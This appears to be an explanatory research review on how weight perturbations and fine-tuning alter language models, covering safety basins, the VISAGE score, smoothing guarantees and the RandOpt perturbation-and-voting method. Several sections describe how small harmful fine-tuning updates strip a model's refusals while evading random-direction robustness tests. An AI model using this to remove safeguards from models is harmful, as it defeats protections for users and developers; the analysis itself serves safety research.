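# How far small weight changes can move a fine-tuned model's behaviour

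## What counts as a small weight change, and how is a change in behaviour measured?

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic steps, most of them multiplication by big tables of numbers. Those numbers are the model's weights, and a mid-sized open model has about 7 billion of them.

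Training usually sets a model's weights in two stages. A developer first pre-trains the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or on a reward for good answers. Fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. It costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone with modest hardware can do it to a model whose weights are public, so it matters how much of a model's behaviour a small further change to the weights can undo.

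Researchers usually treat a model's weights as one long list θ, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moves the model from θ₀ to θ₁, and the difference θ₁ − θ₀ is the update. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks, calls this difference a task vector. A weight perturbation is any vector added to the weights, whether drawn at random or chosen for its effect, so an update is one kind of perturbation.

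### Length, relative length and KL divergence

The simplest measure of a perturbation is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a typical example from *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging fine-tuned copies of a multilingual decision model, the released weights have length 1427.2, and one fine-tuning run moved them by 6.34.

Dividing one by the other gives a relative change of 0.44%. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), which examines models for Earth observation, applies the same ratio to each weight matrix separately. *TopoTuner* (2026) measures relative change differently, taking each weight's change as a share of that weight's own size and then averaging. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average was 12.57%, although only 14.63% of the weights moved by more than a millionth. The 0.44% and 12.57% figures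 come from different models, so they are not directly comparable, but much of the gap is probably due to how the two measures are calculated. A weight that starts near zero can grow several times over and add almost nothing to the total length.

Counts of changed weights are even less reliable. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning updates appeared sparse because of bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to register very small changes. The same training in 32-bit numbers gave identical performance and no sparsity.

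The length of a weight change depends on the choice of norm. *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026) points out that random perturbations usually treat the weights as one vector, but that each matrix can instead be measured separately by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The two measures can differ a lot. For example, a perturbation of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with length 1 as a vector has a spectral norm of 1 if all the change lies in a single direction (a rank-one matrix), but about 1/32 if its entries are random.

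KL divergence compares the two models' outputs, not their weights. At each position in a text, let p(v) be the probability that the original model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability from the changed model. The divergence at that position is the sum over all tokens of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)), and the reported figure is an average over positions. Suppose the original model gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%. If a perturbation lowers "yes" to 55%, the KL divergence is about 0.005. If it lowers "yes" to 50%, the divergence is about 0.020, so doubling the shift roughly quadruples the divergence.

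### A random step of length 84

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and we add to each an independent random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.001. Each weight changes very little. About two-thirds change by less than 0.001, and fewer than one in ten thousand change by more than 0.004.

The whole vector is much larger than a typical single entry. Each entry has an average square of 0.001², or one millionth, so the squares of seven billion entries add up to about 7,000. The vector's length is the square root of that sum, about 84. A second random draw would give a length that agrees to about three decimal places, because so many independent terms average out.

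Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured the lengths of several real changes to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The last column of the table below gives the level of random noise that would produce a change of the same length, and the row for noise at 0.001 shows the result of the calculation above.

| Change to the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B | Length | Standard deviation of equally long noise |
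|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench (harmful requests), learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 | 0.00000085 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (general instructions), learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 | 0.000003 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 | 0.000038 |
| Distance to the base model it came from | 25.98 | 0.00031 |
| Random noise at 0.001 | 84 | 0.001 |
| Distance to the official "1M" version | 152.06 | 0.0018 |
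| Random noise at 0.003 | 251 | 0.003 |
| Distance to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1820.83 | 0.022 |

The random step is more than three times as long as the distance from the base model to the assistant, and over a thousand times as long as the AdvBench update. Yet it does not change the model's safety, maths or general-knowledge scores.

Part of the reason is that a random direction in so many dimensions is very likely to be almost perpendicular to any given direction. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For two random vectors, the dot product is a sum of 7 billion terms, each as likely to be negative as positive, so most of them cancel. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a sum of n such terms could reach the order of n but very likely stays near the order of √n. The product of the lengths grows like n, so the cosine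 is about 1/√n, which *DNT* (2025), a paper on training transformers, states as a theorem. For 7 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.000012, which puts the angle within a thousandth of a degree of 90 degrees.

The same holds between a random vector and any one direction fixed in advance, so the random step of length 84 moves only about 0.001 (84 × 0.000012) along that direction. The AdvBench update has a length of 0.071, so it moves about seventy times as far along its own direction.

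Updates from training are not random in this sense. *Altair-Nidhogg* reports a distance of 6.67 between two fine-tuned versions of the same model. If each version is 6.34 from the original model, perpendicular updates would have left them 9.0 apart. The shorter distance implies a cosine of about 0.45 between the two updates, tens of thousands of times what would be expected by chance.

### Where the measures disagree

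A very large weight change can leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Crisostomi gives the standard example. If we reorder the neurons in one layer and reorder the next layer's connections to match, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer with d neurons allows d! (d factorial) such orderings, and most of them lie far from the original in weight space, even though their KL divergence from it is zero.

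Weight updates of similar length can also have very different effects. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports experiments with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The researchers trained only a small subset of the LoRA entries, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. They chose some subsets at random and others by using a short test run to identify promising entries. At similar update lengths, training the random subsets barely changed the model's 25 most likely next tokens, while training the selected subsets did change them. On GSM8K, training 10,000 random entries raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 9.5% to 9.8%, while training 10,000 selected entries raised it to 64.2%.

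Shenfeld and colleagues tested which measure best predicts forgetting. They trained a small image network on two tasks, fine-tuned it on one, and measured how much it forgot of the other. KL divergence on the fine-tuning task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with between 34% and 58% for the weight-based measures. Some small weight changes caused forgetting, while some large ones did not.

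For language models the KL figure fell to 0.71, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found an even weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Their correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which gives an R² of only 0.27 for a straight-line fit. KL divergence looks like the better guide to behaviour, but it covers only the inputs used to compute it, so a model can stay close to the original on maths prompts and drift on everything else.

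### The loss landscape

The loss measures how badly a model does on some data. In pre-training, it is high when the model gives low probability to the token that came next. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, like altitude as a function of position on a map. People also draw it with a benchmark score instead of the loss.

A basin is a region around a model in which a given score hardly changes and outside which it falls. In Chen and colleagues' more exact definition, a model has a basin of size σ on a benchmark if random noise with standard deviation σ lowers its average score by no more than a set tolerance. Because basin size depends on the benchmark, one model can have a wide basin for general knowledge and a narrow one for coding.

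How much a small weight change raises the loss depends on its direction. Near a point where the gradient is zero, a step δ raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along an eigenvector of H, this equals half the curvature times the squared step length. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) computed the full Hessian of a tiny GPT trained on Shakespeare and found that the largest curvature was about 217 and most were near zero. By this formula, a step of 0.1 along the direction of highest curvature raises the loss by about 1.1, while the same step along an eigenvector with curvature 0.01 raises it by 0.00005. Directions with high curvature are called sharp, and directions with almost none are called flat.

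For 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody writes it out. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) instead compute the Hessian's product with a given direction, for models of up to 100 billion parameters. They move the weights slightly forward and then slightly backward along that direction, and compare the gradients at the two points.

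The Fisher information matrix F measures how fast the model's output probabilities change as its weights change. Computing it requires the model's own predictions but no correct answers. For a small weight change δ, the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the change is about ½ δᵀFδ. Suppose a toy model has a single weight w and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) and "no" otherwise. Its Fisher information is the probability of "yes" times the probability of "no". At w = 0, both answers are equally likely and the Fisher information is 0.25. At w = 6, the probability of "yes" is 99.75% and the Fisher information is about 0.0025. The same small change to w therefore causes about a hundredth as much divergence at w = 6 as at w = 0.

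From here on, "mode" means a trained set of weights with low loss, as it does in the study of loss landscapes. People also use the word for a chatbot's way of responding, as when they say that a model has slipped into a refusing mode, but here the term for that is "behaviour".

Two modes have mode connectivity if a continuous path of low loss joins them, and linear mode connectivity if that path is a straight line. The loss barrier of a path is the most that the loss rises above its value at the ends. A behaviour-preserving set contains all the weights that give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, exactly or within a tolerance. All the reordered networks described above belong to one such set.

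### Scoring behaviour

The most fine-grained measure of behaviour is the set of token probabilities. The model computes these from its logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. Token probabilities reflect any shift in behaviour, including many that no user would notice.

A coarser measure is whether the model's top choice of token changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often these flips occur in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The flip rate grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. When a perturbation moves the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows like ε². Cutting the divergence a hundredfold therefore cuts the flips only about tenfold. The conversion from KL divergence to flips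 also varies about fourfold between models and texts, so the same KL figure in two reports can correspond to quite different flip rates. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, tracks the flip rate much more closely, with a median of 1.05 flips per unit of total variation.

Benchmarks are coarser still, because they mark each finished answer right or wrong and report the share that were right. Chen and colleagues saw the wording of answers change under noise while the final answer stayed correct, a change that a benchmark score would not reflect. For qualities such as harmfulness or honesty there is often no answer key, so a judge, usually another language model, rates each response. The ratings include the judge's errors, and applying a cut-off between "safe" and "harmful" reduces them to two categories again.

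The choice of score changes the shape of the landscape, so a claim that behaviour is stable or collapses depends on the score used. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B has a smooth landscape when they score it by likelihood, and a flat-bottomed basin with steep sides when they mark its generated answers right or wrong. Similarly, in the yes-or-no example, the probability of "yes" falls gradually from 60% to 49%, but the answer switches only once.

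Three questions remain once the terms are defined. Which behaviours can a weight change of a given size produce? Which directions of change lead to those behaviours, given that a random step moves the weights so little along any one of them? Which paths between two working models pass only through models that also work?

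## What happens to a model's behaviour when its weights are moved at random?

A random step moves a model very little along any one direction, which suggests that it should have little effect on behaviour. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested this on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They moved each model's weights in steps along a random direction, and at each step gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that the model did not refuse, and used a keyword search for typical refusal phrases to identify refusals.

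They rescaled the random direction in each layer to the same length as that layer's weights. The step size α is therefore a fraction of that length, so at α = 0.1, a layer whose weights have length 50 moves by 5. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 because the models broke down completely beyond that range.

The attack success rate stayed as low as the original model's for some distance in either direction, then rose sharply, almost like a step function. Peng and colleagues named the safe region a safety basin. They found the same shape with a second set of prompts and with a language model as the judge. The basin was wider for the 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 than for the 7-billion-weight one.

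At α = −0.25, LLaMA2-7B-chat correctly added up a startup's spending over two years but also began writing a guide to creating viruses. At α = 0.25, it still refused to write the guide but got the sum wrong. At either extreme of α, it produced gibberish. A keyword search counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, so a high attack success rate there does not mean the model gives useful help with causing harm.

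### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues condensed each landscape into one number, VISAGE, which is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate (in per cent) over values of α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and over three random directions. LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85.32. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 scored 73.26 in one table and 77.37 in another, so the score for a single model can vary by about four points.

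The formula also leaves out any perturbed model with an attack success rate of 100%. Two models that are perfectly safe inside their basins and completely unsafe outside would therefore both score 100, even if one basin extended to α = 0.4 and the other only to 0.1. If the formula counted every perturbed model, they would score 80 and 20. Taken literally, then, VISAGE measures the depth of a basin more than its width, and Peng and colleagues describe it as an average depth.

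The score, and therefore the safety basin, depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) as well as the model. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an early Mistral model, its score fell from 74.11 to 20.78.

Peng and colleagues proposed the VISAGE score to predict how well a model's safety will survive fine-tuning. They supported it by comparing two models, each fine-tuned on ten harmful examples. LLaMA2, which had the higher score, then complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests, and Vicuna complied with 89.2%. LLaMA2 was safer by only four points, and both models had lost nearly all their protection.

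Later results support the prediction less well. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) computed VISAGE with 100 random directions and fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. They chose the examples in three ways, and this table shows the results for the examples chosen at random.

| Model | VISAGE before | VISAGE after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
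|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 | 57.0 | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 67.7 | 52.8 | 3.2% | 9.8% |

Qwen2.5 started with the higher VISAGE score and ended up less safe. The same happened with the other two ways of choosing examples. Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model, which may explain part of the reversal but also makes scores hard to compare across models. The score is more informative within a single model, because in both models the selections that lowered VISAGE most also raised the attack success rate most. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the score this way to compare methods of repairing a single fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The best method scored 56.1.

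### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues thought basins were specific to safety. When they tested LLaMA2-7B-chat on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they found no flat region with steep sides. The algebra score peaked at α = 0.2, away from the original model. But the algebra test has only 100 questions, so a score near 30% has a standard error of almost five points. Such a small peak could easily be due to chance.

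Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, later retitled *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape*. They applied equally strong noise to every weight, tested general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety, and found a basin for each. Pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later fine-tuning creates smaller ones inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. As the noise grows, a model therefore loses its specialised skills first and its basic command of language last.

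In one of their tables, the coding score had already fallen to zero at a noise level of 0.006, likely because one wrong token can make a program fail. If noise gave each token a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token program would come out intact only 13% of the time. A refusal, by contrast, is often settled in its first few words.

Basins also grow with model size. Chen and colleagues report that they emerge as models get larger and steadily more resistant to random noise. This agrees with the wider basin Peng and colleagues saw at 13 billion weights, and might help explain why an older 7-billion-weight model showed no clear basins for knowledge.

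Nobody can test every direction, so Chen and colleagues used a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions preserve its safety score at a noise level of 0.01. A sample of 44 directions would be enough to support this claim if all of them preserved the score, because the chance of that happening would be just under 1% if only 90% of directions did.

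The noise level in this test is puzzling, though. Noise at 0.01 gives a step of length 837, but Chen and colleagues list a basin radius of 250.99 for the same model, which corresponds to noise at 0.003. Coding had also already collapsed at a noise level well below 0.01. Safety may withstand much more noise than coding does, but 0.003 is the more cautious figure for the model as a whole.

### Is the basin a product of right-or-wrong scoring?

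Chen and colleagues found a smooth landscape when they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood. The flat floor and steep sides of a basin might therefore come from marking answers as right or wrong, in which case we can learn little about the model from them.

They accept part of this objection, but they base their case for the basin on the model's generated answers, which are also what users receive. If the score stays flat, users keep getting correct answers even though the probabilities behind those answers have changed.

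Other evidence suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. Larger models have wider basins under the same kind of scoring, so something about the models must differ. The basin also disappears along certain directions, even though the scoring is unchanged.

### The worst direction

Besides random directions, Chen and colleagues looked at the worst-case direction, the one along which a model's performance falls fastest. Here there was no wide, flat region. The score dropped sharply almost at once, as if the original model stood at the edge of a cliff. (The cliff exists because a few directions have far higher curvature than the rest.)

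They then plotted the score along the directions in which fine-tuning had moved the model. The curves for benign fine-tuning had a basin, much like those for random directions. Adversarial fine-tuning, meaning training on data chosen to break the model's safeguards, moved the weights in nearly the worst direction and quickly degraded the model's abilities, doing more damage than benign fine-tuning did over the same distance.

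An update much smaller than the basin's radius may still be harmful, because the radius describes typical random directions. The basin of Qwen2.5-7B has a radius of 251, and fine-tuning on AdvBench moves the model by only 0.071, about 3,500 times less. But even a random step of length 251 moves the model far less along the AdvBench direction than the update does.

Sampling more random directions would not solve the problem, because harmful directions are too rare. A random direction with a cosine of even 0.01 with the AdvBench direction would be more than 800 standard deviations from the average. A model could therefore pass any feasible number of random tests and still be easy to break on purpose.

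A basin's radius also doesn't reliably limit how far a model's weights can move before it stops working. Qwen2.5-Math-7B works, although its weights are 1,821 from those of the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B, about seven times the basin's radius. Training can produce a working model at distances where random noise would almost certainly destroy it.

Chen and colleagues conclude more narrowly that benign fine-tuning should preserve earlier abilities if it stays inside the basin. Even this claim seems too strong when applied to safety. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmless Dolly examples, the success rate of attacks on the model rose sixfold. That run probably moved the weights by a few units at most, since Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 3.14 after training on Alpaca, a similar dataset, at half the learning rate.

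Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, found the same unevenness using a different reference direction. They subtracted the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version to get what they call the alignment direction. LLaMA-2-7B stayed safe when its weights were moved far along this direction, but its safety declined sharply when they were moved slightly along a harmful fine-tuning direction. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin.

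Harmful updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.00063. But only some perpendicular directions are dangerous, because almost every random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and random steps leave safety intact over long distances. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that perpendicular movement endangers safety is therefore too broad.

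Their defence still works reasonably well. It penalises any movement away from the alignment direction during fine-tuning. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, it cut unsafe answers from 17.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.0%, and accuracy on the intended task stayed at 84.3%. Since the penalty applies to nearly all movement, it may help partly by keeping the weight change small.

### Can basin size guarantee safety?

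Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage that any fine-tuning, including adversarial fine-tuning, can do to a noise-smoothed model. Such a model's score is the average over many copies of the original model, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights.

Fine-tuning shifts the centre of the cloud by some update δ. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the noisy copies after fine-tuning lie where copies already lay before. A model that did well across the old cloud must then do fairly well across the new one. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard form of this bound is:

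smoothed score after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(smoothed score before) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the update, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The guarantee doesn't depend on the direction of δ, so it covers even the worst direction.

The guarantee depends on σ, but the basin's radius is about 84,000 times σ for a model with 7 billion weights. The next table gives the bound for a smoothed score that starts at 99%, first at the noise level of Qwen2.5-7B's basin and then at five times that level.

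| Length of the update | Guaranteed score, σ = 0.003 | Guaranteed score, σ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 95% |
| 0.071 (AdvBench fine-tuning) | practically 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 (gentlest Alpaca fine-tuning) | practically 0% | practically 0% |

Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region for Qwen2.5-7B. The AdvBench update is seven times as long, so the theorem does not protect against it, or even against gentle ordinary fine-tuning. The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies, so a developer who releases a single set of weights without noise has no formal assurance about that model.

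Larger basins would make the bound more useful, and Chen and colleagues showed that training can enlarge them. At each training step, their method adds fresh random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and uses it to update the clean ones. This favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly. In the first version of their paper, they reported that basins could easily grow fivefold and attributed this to the large number of spare weights in language models.

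A fivefold increase would extend protection to updates of about 0.01, as the right-hand column shows, but not to the AdvBench update. To guarantee a score of 90% after that update, σ would have to be about 0.068, 23 times its current value. Noise that strong would probably be larger than most of the model's weights. Larger basins may still have other benefits. The theorem also gives some robustness to changes in the input, because a small change to a layer's input has the same effect as some small change to its weights.

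## Do random nearby weights contain models that are better at particular tasks?

In a flat basin, random noise barely changes a model's average score, but individual noisy copies could still differ a lot. If half of them gain five points and half lose five, the average stays the same, but someone who tested thousands of copies could keep the good ones. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, argue that a small pre-trained model has almost no better models near it, while a large one is densely surrounded by "task experts", each good at something different.

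### Solution density

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation ε raises a model's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Each entry of ε is an independent random number with standard deviation 0.001, so for a model with 7 billion weights, ε is the random step of length 84 described earlier. If 30 of 1,000 perturbed copies beat the original by five points or more, the density at a five-point margin is 3%.

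Density rose steadily with model size, at several margins, across the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Out of 500 perturbed copies of each model, the share that matched or beat the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

These percentages are less striking than they look. If noise didn't help or harm a model on average and only shuffled which questions it got right, about half the copies would match or beat the original. Chen and colleagues had already found that larger models have wider basins, meaning that the same noise that damages a small model's arithmetic leaves a large model's intact. Most of the rise from 0% could therefore come from these wider basins.

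Gan and Isola tested whether the better copies are specialists by ranking 500 perturbed copies on each of seven tasks in maths, coding, writing and chemistry. They averaged the correlation between the rankings over all pairs of tasks and subtracted the result from 1. This "spectral discordance" is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. It rose with model size, and they concluded that the copies are specialists.

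That conclusion is less certain than the one about density. Scores that differ only by luck are also uncorrelated between tasks, so discordance would be close to 1 even if every copy had the same abilities. Luck certainly played some part, because the models in these measurements sampled each token according to its probability. A better test would be to give the same copies new questions and see whether they still do better at the same tasks.

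In a much smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained a network to continue a curve from its preceding values, then tried 1,000 random perturbations of its weights and looked for ones that correctly continued a straight line. With no pre-training, the perturbations hardly changed the predictions. After pre-training on a mixture of lines, sine waves, sawtooths and other shapes, they produced many different continuations, and some followed the line closely. After pre-training on lines alone, the original network was already nearly perfect, so perturbations could not improve it. Useful perturbations therefore seem to depend on both varied pre-training and room to improve on the task.

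### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make N copies of the model, usually 5,000, and add different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the K best copies, usually 50.
4. Put each new question to all K copies and return the most common answer.

RandOpt computes no gradients, and no copy has to wait for another. On a cluster of 200 graphics processors, a run with 2,000 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a fully open model, took 3.2 minutes and reached 70% on Countdown. (The noise was not quite independent. A quirk in the code gave weight matrices of the same shape the same noise, but in a check on a smaller model independent noise scored 55.6% against 54.0%, so this probably matters little.)

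The next table shows some of their results at equal training compute. PPO is an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. Evolution strategies, explained below, combine many random perturbations into one update. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and in USPTO, the model identifies the type of a chemical reaction.

| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with voting |
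|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MBPP | 69.5% | 76.3% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 75.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, USPTO | 27.2% | 40.2% | 51.0% | 45.2% | 43.0% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 62.5% |

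RandOpt does well here, but it has 50 copies of the model vote on each question, while PPO and GRPO give one answer. When Gan and Isola used voting for PPO and GRPO too, all three methods reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo. RandOpt did substantially worse with one copy than with 50.

The last row also suggests some of the baselines were weak. GRPO did not improve Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown there, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used GRPO to raise the same model's score from 8.1% to about 50%, after searching for good settings.

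Gan and Isola examined how much of RandOpt's gain comes from better reasoning. They tested Qwen2.5-3B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, using a strict checker that rejects a correct number in the wrong format. RandOpt scored 86.7%. On 19.0% of all the questions, the original model had the right number in the wrong format and RandOpt fixed the format. On another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and RandOpt's was right. RandOpt got 0.7% wrong that the original model had answered correctly.

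About three-fifths of the gain therefore comes from formatting. Even the 12.3% doesn't show that any single copy reasons better, because a vote can correct mistakes that each copy often makes. Suppose each copy has a 40% chance of answering correctly, and otherwise gives one of many wrong answers, none with a chance above 10%. Among 50 copies, the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong one gets at most about 5, so the group is nearly always right.

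Gan and Isola moved some of the benefit into a single model by fine-tuning the original Qwen2.5-3B on answers from the 50 copies. This raised its score from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for the vote. One set of weights can evidently hold much of the improvement, although the last step in finding those weights was ordinary fine-tuning.

### The same gains from a frozen model

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the gains and examines which parts of RandOpt are necessary. With the original code, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 25.2 points on Countdown and 19.0 on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. These gains are larger than those Gan and Isola reported.

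They then added noise to only one of the model's blocks, the repeated layers that make up a transformer. Performance on Countdown improved greatly whichever block they chose. Adding noise to a single component of the first block produced at least 85% of the full gain. So if there are experts near the original weights, finding them doesn't require a coordinated change across the network.

Next they left the weights unchanged. Each "copy" was the same model with its own list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which they added to the logits at every step and for every question. As before, they scored the copies on a small set of examples, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by voting.

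A fixed bias of this kind makes some words slightly more likely throughout a copy's answers and others less likely. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the random numbers had a standard deviation of 2. A bias of that size reverses the order of the leading token and one that trails it by 1 logit in about 36% of copies, but if the gap is 10 logits, it does so in only about one copy in 5,000. The bias therefore mostly affects choices between tokens with similar logits, such as whether a solution begins with "First" or "Let", and the solutions then diverge.

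In the table below, "averaged weights" means a single model whose weights are the average of selected noisy copies, and "sampling and voting" means 50 random answers from the original model, with no selection. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems. In ROCStories, the model must put a story's sentences in the right order.

| Task, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Original | Sampling and voting | Weight noise, 5,000 copies | Logit noise, 1,000 copies | Averaged weights |
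|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 68.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 62.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 49.8% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 36.5% |
| MBPP | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 66.1% |
| ROCStories | 65.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 31.9% |

Logit noise matched or beat weight noise on five of the seven tasks, with a fifth as many copies. At 1,000 copies each, the gap on MATH-500 was wider, 81.3% to 74.7%. Dufour and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison on four models and seven tasks, using the original code and 5,000 copies of each kind. The difference was not statistically significant in 22 of the 28 model-task pairs. Logit noise did better in three of the remaining six and worse in the other three.

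Sampling and voting alone comes close to both on this model, but the two papers report very different accuracies for it. Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for voting on Countdown, barely above the original model, which made RandOpt's 85.0% seem like evidence that the nearby weights contain experts. Dufour and colleagues got 92.0% for voting with the same model under the original protocol. If that figure is right, most of the case for experts on Countdown no longer holds.

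Selection does matter for weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling and voting reached 24.9%, weight noise 33.2% and logit noise 40.4%. Ordinary sampling cannot benefit from selection because its randomness is new for every question. A noisy copy keeps the same quirks across questions, so quirks that suit the task will also help on new questions.

Sometimes the quirk is just a tendency to give one answer. On USPTO, always naming the most common type of reaction would score 31.9%, and all three Qwen models scored exactly 31.9% with both kinds of noise. Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 6.3%, so its rise to 31.9% is a large gain in chemistry by Gan and Isola's definition.

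### Does weight noise do anything that logit noise cannot?

Dufour and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the two kinds of noise should behave alike. For a small perturbation σε, the logits ℓ on a given text change approximately in a straight line:

ℓ(θ + σε) ≈ ℓ(θ) + σJε

J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. Noise in any part of the network mainly acts by adding something to the logits. This was tested on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at positions where noise changed the model's top choice of token. A linear approximation based on J predicted the same new token 89.7% of the time at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004. The approximation is therefore already rough at 0.003, the strongest noise that RandOpt uses.

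This argument proves less than it might seem to, because every change to a model's weights affects its answers through the logits, including fine-tuning that teaches it something new. The important difference is that weight noise shifts the logits differently for each text, because J varies with the text, while the random bias is the same for every text. Only the experiments show that this difference hardly matters for these benchmarks.

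Dufour and colleagues conclude that useful structure near the original weights isn't needed to explain these gains, but they don't rule out that it exists. Their language experiments also used models with at most 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion.

### The best of many copies looks better than it is

Any method that tests thousands of copies and keeps the highest scorers will tend to overstate their accuracy, because some of them score well by luck. Suppose 1,000 copies all have a true accuracy of 65%, and each answers 200 questions with its luck independent of the others. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and the best would typically score about 76%. That copy would look like an expert with an 11-point gain, but it would score about 65% on new questions. Real copies agree on many questions, which makes their scores vary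 less but doesn't remove the bias.

Dufour and colleagues got very similar results. Most of the apparent advantage of their top-ranked copies was luck. Their best noisy copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown gained 11 points on the questions used to select it and 2.4 on new ones. In another check on new questions, top-ranked copies averaged 69.7%, unselected random copies 69.4% and the original model 67.7%.

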